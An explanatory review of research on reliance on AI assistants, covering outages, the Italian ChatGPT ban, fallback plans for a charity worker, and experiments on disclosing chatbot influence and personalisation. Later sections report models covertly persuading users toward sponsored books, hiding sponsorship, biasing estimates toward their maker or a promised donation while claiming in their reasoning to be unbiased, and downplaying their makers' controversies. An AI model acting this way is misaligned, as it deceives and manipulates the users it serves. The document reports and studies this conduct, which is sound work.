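In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked ten heavy users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days in a row. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer, a DJ and a private English teacher. Whenever the participants felt the urge to use a model, they wrote a diary entry about the task and how they felt, for a total of 200 entries. The researchers interviewed each of them afterwards.

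People put tasks off until they could use a model again, or dropped them. They also lowered their standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct their English before writing to their professor, decided that the English didn't have to be perfect. Many underestimated how long their work would take. They found web searches laborious because they had to think of the right keywords, and they hesitated to ask other people. One was afraid of looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. But some who did ask found people more helpful than the models.

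The four days also had benefits. People understood their work better when they had to build the reasoning themselves, and felt more strongly that the result was theirs. They had time for fewer tasks, so they had to decide which mattered, and some realised they had been handing over the core of their profession.

Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people had reorganised their work around the models, not that they had lost skill. Nobody tested the participants' skills before or after, so the diaries can't show which explanation is right. All ten believed that using the models had held back their skills, and the developer described themself as one "who can't even catch a bug". The study probably also missed some of the worst disruption. One student would have refused to take part if a coding assignment had been due that week. Everyone knew the models would be back on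 the fifth day, so they could usually postpone a task with little trouble.

Surveys can reach more people, but they record only what people expect. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) surveyed English-speaking adults online in September 2024. Of 170 respondents, 15.3% expected a significant impact at work if AI tools became unavailable, and 34.1% expected one in their private lives. However, the question about private life mentioned navigation apps, so many respondents may have been thinking of those. The paper also gives exactly 15.3 and 34.1 percentage points as the gaps between work and private life on two measures of how much people care about accuracy, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people depend more on AI in private life than at work.

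### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban as a natural experiment. They compared the change in Italian users' activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with the change in Austria, France and Spain. The study included over 36,000 users, and its results cover the first four working days of the ban.

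The ban had no detectable effect on the share of users who produced any output on a given day, which averaged about 23%. But Italian users closed fewer issues (reported bugs or other tasks that need attention). The probability of closing one on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%.

Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their probability of producing output rose by about two percentage points, though this was only borderline significant. A measure of how many of their proposed changes other programmers accepted also rose, and this increase remained significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. One possible reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong at the time. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT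 may also have distracted people.

The evidence on beginners has weaknesses. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone whose account dated from 2017 or later as less experienced, although a veteran programmer can open a new account. The ban was also easy to evade, and Italian searches for VPN services, which can hide a user's location, rose sharply after it began. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available throughout.

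*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban and reached a different conclusion. It compared programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using data on 88,022 GitHub users from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and less experienced programmers had gained the most from it.

Both results could be right if programmers spent the first few days finishing work they already understood and got stuck only when they started something new. For a charity planning for the loss of its assistant, the longer study is probably the better guide, because software projects take weeks. But a longer period also gives unrelated differences between the countries more time to affect the result.

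Bonabi and colleagues also found that the ban reduced programmers' use of languages that were new to them by 8.4%, which they interpret as a loss of learning. The drop suggests that ChatGPT helped people attempt unfamiliar work, but someone can publish code in a new language without being able to write it alone. GitHub records include no test of skill like Shen and Tamkin's quiz, so neither study of the ban shows whether ChatGPT had made Italian programmers more or less skilled.

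### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Short outages are common. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 709 disrupted software developers' access to AI models for between one and 24 hours, with an average of about 3.6 hours. OpenAI had 175 of those disruptions, totalling 887 hours, or about 5.5% of the period. Its services were not necessarily completely down for all that time, because an incident may affect only one function or some users.

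Wu measured the effects on people who write programs that trade automatically on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Its records show when someone releases a new program and when existing programs trade. The table gives the number of accounts releasing new programs after an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, relative to the usual number.

| Day | Accounts releasing a new trading program | 95% interval |
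|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal. Wu suggests that the outage delayed both programs in final testing, which came out late that day, and programs still in development, which came out late two days afterwards. The rebound on the third day fits this explanation but could be due to chance.

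Wu has to infer who uses AI because the blockchain doesn't record it. The inference is fairly convincing because the same group of accounts released other kinds of programs at almost the normal rate, and a general internet failure would probably have reduced those too. The result also barely changed when Wu allowed for outages at cloud companies. But the result doesn't show that anyone had lost a skill, because a programmer who expects the assistant back by the afternoon has good reason to wait, even if they could do the work alone.

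Programs that were already running mostly traded as usual during outages. Trades that exploit price differences between exchanges ran at 0.99 times their normal rate. A rarer kind, the forced sale of a borrower's collateral, did decline, and Wu could not establish why. AI had helped people write these programs but wasn't needed to run them. The charity worker could use the assistant in a similar way, for example to build a report template or a spreadsheet that checks the totals. These would still work during an outage. If the assistant wrote every report from scratch, the worker would have no such tools to use when it went down.

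### What customer-support agents retained

The best evidence that people can keep some of the benefit of an AI tool when it is unavailable comes from a company's customer-support agents. Their tool suggested replies while they chatted with customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) examined what happened during the tool's outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle.

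When an outage cut off the suggestions one month after agents got the tool, they were not much faster than before they had it. After three months, they handled chats faster even during outages. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved in this way, but those who had often ignored them did not. The agents seem to have learned from the suggestions, since anyone who only copied them should have slowed down as soon as the suggestions stopped.

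These results call for caution. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages than before the tool arrived, but only 10% to 15% shorter when the tool was working. The tool probably didn't slow agents down, so customers may have had easier problems during outages, which were rare and didn't happen at random. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had no record of whether individual chats solved the customer's problem, so they could measure only speed. Agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them closely may have been keener to learn in the first place.

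*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) contrasts these agents with the Turkish students who did worse in their exam after using open chat. An agent can revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacts and apply the lesson to the next chat, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the practice. Tsipursky presents this explanation as a hypothesis, because neither study tested it. The charity worker seems closer to the student, because the assistant supplies a whole report and the funder may not react for months, if at all. The charity could make learning more likely by keeping funders' comments beside the paragraphs they refer to, so that the worker can see which paragraphs succeeded.

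### Four levels of service for the charity worker

The plan below applies graceful degradation to the charity worker's assistant in four levels. Its time limits are starting points that the charity could adjust after a rehearsal.

| Level | What the worker can use | What triggers it | What the worker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full service | Drafts based on past reports, funders' preferences and current figures | Everything works | The date of the latest figures and of the last backup |
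| 2. Service without memory | Drafts based only on what the worker types or attaches | The assistant can't load its memory or the connected files, or the worker switches memory off | "This draft ignores past reports and promises. Check the funder's file before using it." |
| 3. Templates and saved files | A report template, past reports, figures, contacts and promises, all on the charity's own computer | The assistant gives no usable answer for 15 minutes, or the vendor announces an outage | "Drafting is unavailable. Your files are from Monday. One report is due within three working days." |
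| 4. Manual checklist | A printed page with deadlines, phone numbers, promises to funders and the steps for writing a report | The worker can't open the files either | The printing date, and whom to call about the files |

The second level is the easiest to overlook and may be the most dangerous. The assistant still writes fluently, so the worker may not notice that the draft leaves out a promise the charity made last year. If the system switched to this level silently, the worker would still get drafts but would be less able to judge them. The warning should therefore appear on the draft and stay there until the worker has opened the funder's file.

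At the third level, the worker has to decide whether to wait. The average disruption in Wu's registry would end long before the worker could finish a report unaided, so if the report is due next month, it makes sense to do something else, as the Korean participants did. If it is due within three working days, the worker should start writing at once. The message includes the deadline so that they don't have to work this out under pressure.

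A second AI company could provide another backup, but both services might fail together. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT along with many other services. In Wu's registry, 27% of the disruptions for which companies gave a cause were due to a failure at a cloud provider they relied on. Companies rarely gave a cause, so this percentage is uncertain, but the risk of a shared failure is a good reason to keep the template and files on a computer that can open them without an internet connection. The assistant could copy the latest versions there every night.

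When full service returns, the system should keep whatever the worker wrote during the outage and offer comments on it, instead of replacing it with a new draft. It should also ask before learning from that text. Otherwise, if the worker left out the section on volunteers because they had only a day to write the report, the assistant might record this as a preference and omit the section from every later report.

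The charity could rehearse the plan with one of the two reports the worker already writes unaided each year. The worker would start with only the printed page, note what was missing, and then open the saved files. This might reveal that a phone number is out of date. It would also show whether the problem is missing information or a lack of skill. The new colleague, for example, might have everything on the list and still need another person's help.

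### When the system doesn't come back

Waiting does not help if a company withdraws its system permanently. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Users could export their old chats or continue them with a newer model, but they could not keep GPT-4o itself.

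Two weeks may be enough to save files but not to recover a skill, since the charity worker would normally write less than one report in that time.

When a company fails, users may lose more. In late 2024 Embodied, the maker of a companion robot for children called Moxie, warned owners that it was closing and that the robots would stop working because they relied on its servers. It later released software that let owners keep the robots working by running their own server, though this was mainly useful to people with some technical skill.

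Closures are also hard to study because a closed app may no longer appear in the app store. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines events since November 2022 in which companies disrupted people's relationships with AI companions. The researchers first searched for events affecting apps that were still running, then had to search separately for services that had shut down. Their list of 19 platforms includes ChatGPT and two other general assistants, since people also use these for company. Losing a companion can cause distress even if the user can still do every task alone, so an exported file solves only part of the problem.

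*Responsible Personalisation*, the paper on robots that adapt to their users, treats rebuilding a user's independence as an ethical requirement when a robot is withdrawn, because someone who has gradually left decisions to the robot may suddenly lose both ability and confidence. The requirements also include deleting or archiving the user's data and supporting people who have become attached to the robot. The paper mentions an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, a robot seal. Deleting Paro's data would protect that person's privacy but would not help them sleep without it.

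The paper doesn't explain how to rebuild independence. Its main worked example is a robot that gives memory and thinking exercises to older people with mild cognitive impairment. The example covers privacy, bias and the user's power to overrule the robot, but has no plan for taking the robot away. Illness may also reduce some of these users' abilities, so they may be unable to return to full independence. The duty would then have to include finding a person or another device to take over.

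A planned withdrawal could take the charity worker through the same four levels over months. With three months' notice, the worker would have about five reports to practise on. They could write the first with the assistant's memory switched off and the next two from the template, with the assistant only checking the finished text. They could write the last two alone while the old system was still available for questions. The Finnish accountants had similar access to their old program while they relearned the calculations.

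Under this plan, the vendor would have to give notice, provide the stored profile in a form people can read, and keep the old version running during the handover. The last is the most expensive, and a bankrupt company may be unable to do any of them. The charity should therefore keep its own copies from the start rather than rely on an export button that may disappear with the company.

### Backup plans in the EU AI Act

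Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It requires technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which may include backup or fail-safe plans but do not have to.

A backup plan keeps the service running, for example by moving it to a second server. A fail-safe plan puts the system into a safe state when it can't continue, for example by stopping a machine. Neither necessarily leaves people able to do the work themselves. A company could make its system more resilient by adding a second server while its users continued to lose the skills they would need if both servers failed.

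Article 15 also applies to the AI system, not to the organisation's whole service. A hospital whose diagnostic AI shuts down safely may still have nobody ready to read the scans. A rule to close this gap would have to make the hospital show that it can provide a stated minimum service with the AI off, and rehearse doing so. The charity worker's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so the charity would have to ask for the four levels in its contract with the vendor or build the last two itself.

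## Experiments on telling users how a system influences them

A person could keep their skills and cope with outages but still let an assistant decide what they care about. Influence disclosure is meant to prevent this. Researchers can test it much faster than they can test skill loss. They tell some people about the influence, then compare their choices or beliefs with those of people who were not told.

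A system can disclose four different things. For the charity worker, the notes above a draft might read:

| What the system discloses | Note above the draft |
|---|---|
| Identity: that it is an AI | "An AI wrote this draft." |
| Data: that it used personal information | "This draft uses your last six reports and your email." |
| Aim: what it is trying to achieve | "This assistant aims to produce drafts you will accept with few changes." |
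| Effect: what difference it made | "Without your profile, the food bank would have come first, and you would probably have left it there." |

Most experiments concern the first three. The last would be the most useful to the worker and is by far the hardest to get right.

### Sponsored books

Two shopping experiments published in April 2026 measured how much a chatbot can steer people towards sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American ebook readers chose a book that they expected to receive. A fifth of the books each person saw were randomly selected to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest. Some people used a search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

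| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without anyone noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

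The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the unlabelled persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. Instructing the chatbot to persuade changed how often people picked a sponsored book, and it did so with all five models. Talking to a chatbot made little difference in itself, since people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

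The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more, and the result is consistent with anything from a 12-point fall to a one-point rise. The labelled group also took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes this comparison less reliable than the others. Labels may help somewhat, but even a 12-point fall would leave almost half of people choosing a sponsored book, nearly twice as many as with the neutral chatbot.

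The chatbots' tactics may explain why labels had so little effect. The chatbots wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they often added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly. Playing down unsponsored books in this way predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praising the sponsored book did, though this is a correlation, because the models chose their tactics to suit each conversation. A "Sponsored" label shows readers which book the chatbot is promoting, but not that it has played down another book they might have preferred.

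Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. About a third kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuaded readers really wanted the books they had chosen. The test is not very sensitive, since most people preferred the dollar however they had chosen their book. When the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups. The drop was about as large among people who had seen labels throughout as among those who hadn't.

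### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

A political experiment had a more encouraging result. In late July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy using facts and evidence (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Participants rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after. The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, and only the information around it varied.

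One group saw no notice. Another saw a card saying they were about to talk to an AI, and a banner repeating this during the chat. The third group's card added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the one not to reveal its goal. Their banner also mentioned the chatbot's aim.

Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice, 13.1 among those who saw the identity notice and 6.3 among those who saw the notice about aims. The identity notice had no meaningful effect, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. This is unsurprising, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no notice wrongly remembered seeing one.

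People who knew the chatbot's aim silently argued against it more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. The card disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide that aim all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide something might put people on guard even if its aim were harmless. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. They warn that people may get used to such notices.

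Reducing a chatbot's influence can also make people less likely to correct their mistakes. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists and was instructed not to deceive. Warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced how far their beliefs were corrected by 23%. A stronger warning, which described the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, reduced it by 28%. A good disclosure would make people resist bad arguments more than good ones, but neither experiment tested for that.

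### Warnings about tailored adverts

Disclosing the use of personal data seems to have less effect. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies with 1,767 participants in total. They showed people political adverts, some of which matched how open each person was to new experiences. A pop-up on half of the matching adverts warned that the style seemed tailored to the reader, probably because of psychological targeting.

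On a five-point scale, people rated matching adverts 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive than the others. The pop-up reduced their ratings by only 0.03 to 0.06 points. Carrella and colleagues conclude that this is practically equivalent to no effect, but they treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, so a pop-up that removed more than half of the advantage could have counted as having practically no effect. Taking simple averages across the three studies, the pop-ups removed about 0.04 points of a 0.18-point advantage, which is a weak effect but perhaps not zero.

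People may also take a warning that an advert is tailored to their personality as a recommendation, since they may reasonably expect to like an advert that suits them. In a study of stock advice, too, people noticed that the advice was tailored and still followed it.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

The charity worker's situation is closer to experiments on writing, where an AI influences people by suggesting the next few words of their sentences. In the social media experiment that Buijsman and colleagues cite, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), the assistant's slant appeared in both what the 1,506 participants wrote and their later opinions.

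A larger study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, tested whether warning people about a biased AI writing assistant reduces its influence on them. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective* reports that 2,582 people took part. They wrote about contentious issues such as the death penalty while the assistant offered biased suggestions. According to The Transmitter, a magazine about neuroscience, their attitudes moved towards the views its suggestions favoured, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation of the bias afterwards made a difference. Most participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

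A simple chart did change how people wrote in a smaller experiment. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked GPT-4o 15 questions from an international survey of values and showed a chart of its answers to some of their 149 Indian and American participants. On average, the share of the final text that came from the AI was 20% lower among people who saw the chart. Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so it seems to have made people warier of the assistant in general rather than helped them recognise its slant. The experiment measured how much of the AI's text people accepted, not whether their opinions changed.

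Some people accept a system's influence even when they know about it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write about politics with and without AI, and had separate readers judge the writers. With AI, writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions, yet preferred the AI-assisted text even when they were aware of them. This comes closest to a test of telling users about a system's effects. The writers may have thought that sounding competent was worth the distortion, in which case the disclosure informed them without changing their choice. When Röttger and colleagues used their data to train models that reduced the distortions, people accepted less of the text.

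### Why the results differ

The results are roughly comparable when each is expressed as the share of influence that disclosure removed. The notice about the chatbot's aims removed about half of its effect on political opinions, and the partisan warnings removed about a quarter. Labels removed about a sixth of the extra sponsored choices that persuasion had produced, and the identity notice removed no measurable influence.

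This is partly because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, while few could have guessed its instructions. But the book buyers also learned something new from their warning, and it helped them much less.

Warnings probably also work better when they state the direction of the bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave another group a general notice that AI systems can be biased, and it reduced persuasion significantly less than the partisan warnings did. Someone told only that a chatbot "may be biased" can't tell whether to correct to the left or to the right. For the charity worker, "this draft favours youth work" should therefore be more useful than "this draft may reflect your past preferences".

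People also need something to rely on besides the system's advice. Participants in the political experiments had their own opinions to argue from. The book buyers had agreed not to look anything up elsewhere, so the chatbot was almost their only source of information about the alternatives. Even buyers who distrusted it could have had no better way of choosing. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has tried the same disclosure on all these tasks.

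The political result may also overstate how well the warning works. People who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion might report less change than they feel, to avoid seeming gullible. The shopping experiments recorded an actual choice, which is harder to adjust for appearances.

### Whether a company would disclose its aims truthfully

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their chatbot's instructions because they had written them. A company with a sponsor has reasons to disclose less. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's aim made people support stronger penalties against the campaign behind it, and a shop that disclosed its chatbot's aim might similarly lose customers.

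In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told 12 models that they worked for a travel site with sponsors, then had a simulated customer ask to book a cheaper, unsponsored flight. When the models mentioned the sponsored flight anyway, they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly about 70% of the time. In a related test, ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of cases, but in only 1.0% when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. Unlike a "Sponsored" label, a table shows the customer the price of the alternative.

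Even an honest company couldn't disclose every influence, because some influence comes from the model's training rather than instructions. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular company. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and rarely admitted that this had affected the estimate. OpenAI's models showed no such bias. In another test, the user promised to give money to a good cause if the model's estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes fell on a particular side of a threshold. Claude models often revised their estimate until it did, while claiming in their reasoning to be unbiased. Alibaba's Qwen models often said openly that they were aiming for the donation.

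Many of these biases are small, and the tests don't rank companies fairly because the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested 21 models on 206 negative news stories about the seven companies that made them, and only some companies' models played down their own maker's controversies. Asking an assistant whether it is steering you is therefore a poor way to find out.

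A statement of aims can also be true but useless, such as "This assistant aims to be helpful". The charity worker would learn what to watch for from a statement such as "Its developer trained it partly on users' ratings, which can favour agreeable answers". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit. An auditor would need to see the system's instructions and any sponsorship contracts, and to test the model, because its leanings may not appear in those documents.

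### What European law covers

European law deals with the four kinds of disclosure unevenly. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI. This disclosure made no difference to persuasion in the experiment, where hardly anyone mistook the machine for a person. It may still be useful where people could make that mistake. Article 5 of the Act concerns manipulation itself.

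Article 27 of the Digital Services Act covers disclosure of the main parameters of recommender systems, which select and rank what people see online. Article 38 covers an option that doesn't use profiling. The main parameters describe how a system ranks things in general, so a charity worker who read that an assistant ranks by "relevance and past activity" still wouldn't know that it had moved the youth project up two places. An option without profiling is more informative because the worker could compare the results with and without it. But an assistant that mainly writes text may well fall outside rules for recommender systems, even when it determines what comes first.

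The closest legal model for disclosing aims is the EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, it requires political adverts to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data for targeting, to give the main parameters and logic of that targeting. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots.

### A record of influence

To tell a user how it affected their choice, a system would have to compare that choice with the one they would have made otherwise. Suppose the charity worker asks the assistant which project to put first in a report to a new funder. The assistant scores each project on how well it fits the funder's brief, then adjusts the scores using the worker's profile. The numbers here are invented.

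| Project | Score without profile | Profile adds | Score with profile | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food bank | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 1st to 2nd |
| Debt advice | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 | 2nd to 3rd |
| Youth project | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 3rd to 1st |
| Lunch club | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 4th to 4th |

The profile moved the youth project from third place to first. The vendor can establish this by running the request with and without the profile. When a chatbot writes its ranking as text, the ranking varies between runs, so the vendor would need several runs of each version. Betley and colleagues found the biases they reported by comparing many answers to paired prompts, because no single answer would have revealed them.

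The change in the list is not yet the effect on the worker. Someone who would have opened with the youth project anyway was not influenced at all, while someone who always takes the top suggestion was influenced completely. The effect is

E = P(opens with youth project, given the list with the profile) − P(opens with youth project, given the list without it),

and on any one report the worker sees only one of the lists.

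The assistant could choose at random whether to show the list made with the profile or the one made without it. Suppose that over a year's 20 reports, the worker opens with the youth project in six of the ten cases with the profile and three of the ten without. The estimate of E is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 42 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Detecting a 30-point effect reliably would take about 40 reports with the profile and 40 without, or four years of reports, and the worker's priorities would probably have changed by then.

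A vendor with thousands of users could estimate an average much sooner, but an average doesn't show who was influenced. In the book experiments, 61 in 100 people chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot, compared with 27 in 100 with the neutral one. At least 34 of those 61 therefore chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion, but nobody can tell which ones.

Randomising also misses slow changes. If a year of seeing the youth project first has changed the worker's own priorities, they may choose it from either list, and E would then be zero. To catch this, the record needs evidence of what the worker thought before they saw the assistant's suggestion. It might contain:

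- the worker's own order, written down before the assistant shows one;
- the assistant's order with and without the profile;
- the profile entries responsible for any difference;
- any sponsorship or vendor instruction that affects the order;
- the order in the report the worker finally sent.

If the worker put the food bank first, saw the assistant's list and then sent a report that opened with the youth project, the record would show the switch and the profile entry that may have prompted it. That would be a good reason to look at the choice again, though it wouldn't prove influence, because the worker might have switched anyway after rereading the funder's brief. Comparing the worker's own first lists over several years could also reveal a gradual drift, although changes in the charity's work might explain it.

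The list without the profile still reflects the model's training and any sponsor's instructions, so it isn't neutral either. Only the vendor can rerun a request without the sponsor's instructions. The record also creates a risk, because it shows which suggestions work on this particular worker. That would be very useful to a vendor that wanted to steer the worker, so the worker should keep the record on the charity's own computer and out of the assistant's memory.

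## Trials of personalisation: usefulness against independence

The main experiments on lost learning can't show what personalisation adds, because they used assistants that didn't remember their users. Other studies have compared assistants with and without information about the user, measuring attachment, choices and flattery. Apparently none has yet measured how well people perform without the assistant.

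### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) separately varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user and whether it remembered that user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences and shows interest in the user's life, while a relationship-avoiding one is cold and formal.

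A prompt can produce either manner, but a user can undo it by asking the chatbot to be friendlier. Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's activations (the values it calculates on the way to each word). They trained the vector on thousands of paired replies, one warm and one distant, so that adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made distant ones more likely. At one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the activations h became

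h′ = h + λv,

where v is the steering vector and λ sets the dose. The trial used five doses from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model as it was. When simulated users asked for a different manner, heavily steered models moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models that had only a prompt moved by about four.

In the month-long arm, 2,028 UK adults were asked to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the single-use arm, 1,506 other people had one session and answered further questions roughly a month later. Within each arm, participants were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (their emotional lives or politics), and a chatbot with or without memory. In the personalised version, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, and the chatbot received the summaries with an instruction to use them. The unpersonalised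 version started afresh every time. Only the month-long arm can test the effect of memory, because people in the single-use arm had no earlier conversations for the chatbot to draw on.

At the end, people were told that the servers would shut down, and could leave at once or stay for no extra pay to say goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice those after a single session, although people were not randomly assigned to the two arms. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots got the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also got a fair number, so the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots was not significant.

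The other two measures differed more clearly. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking people each week how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Distress was 6.0 points higher on a 100-point scale with relationship-seeking chatbots than with relationship-avoiding ones. The wish for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher after a month. After a single use, the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance.

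Meanwhile, the relationship-seeking chatbots' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to four over 20 sessions, and a month of talking to them brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues borrow the distinction between wanting and liking from addiction research, in which people can go on wanting something they like less and less. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this pattern.

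That estimate calls for caution because it depends on whether each person's estimated trend went up or down, however slightly, and because the rise in distress came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Someone can be sad that a daily habit is ending and still manage well without it. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so people may have been responding to agreement as well as warmth.

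The chatbot's memory had much less effect than its manner. People did notice the memory. Asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, those with the personalised version answered 83.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.0 for the others. Yet memory made no detectable difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or to their health. It improved some measures of the relationship, but Kirk and colleagues describe its effects as mostly null. Memory moved people's view of the chatbot three points from "tool" towards "friend", while a relationship-seeking manner moved it more than 14. Even without memory, relationship-seeking chatbots seemed more personalised than relationship-avoiding ones. A warm manner may create much of the feeling of being known, so memory would add little.

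This is reassuring about memory and emotional attachment, at least over four weeks of short conversations on set topics. But it has little bearing on the charity worker, whose assistant holds years of reports and the contents of their email. They would miss the assistant mainly because they couldn't find those reports and emails without it.

### Arguments fitted to a person's life

Personal information has a clearer effect when an AI is arguing for something. In September 2026, Rahman, Cowan and Desai had 240 American investors rank the shares of three drug companies, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again (*Annie, Are You Okay?*, 2026). The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that any order was defensible. The AI argued for an order the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the investor thought.

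Rahman and colleagues varied two kinds of personalisation independently. With personalised style, the AI matched its manner to the investor's personality, for instance by using exclamation marks and emojis for an extravert. With personalised context, it tied its arguments to the investor's job, age, income, household and values. The recommended order, the evidence and the sequence of the argument stayed the same.

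| Kind of personalisation | Changed their ranking without it | Changed their ranking with it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Style | 40.8% | 53.3% |

Only the effect of context remained significant after correction for the number of outcomes. Context also moved people closer to the AI's order, while style had almost no effect on this. People who got personalised context felt more influenced (5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5), but they didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy, more intelligent or more likely to be right. A company that tracked only users' ratings of the AI would therefore miss the change in their choices.

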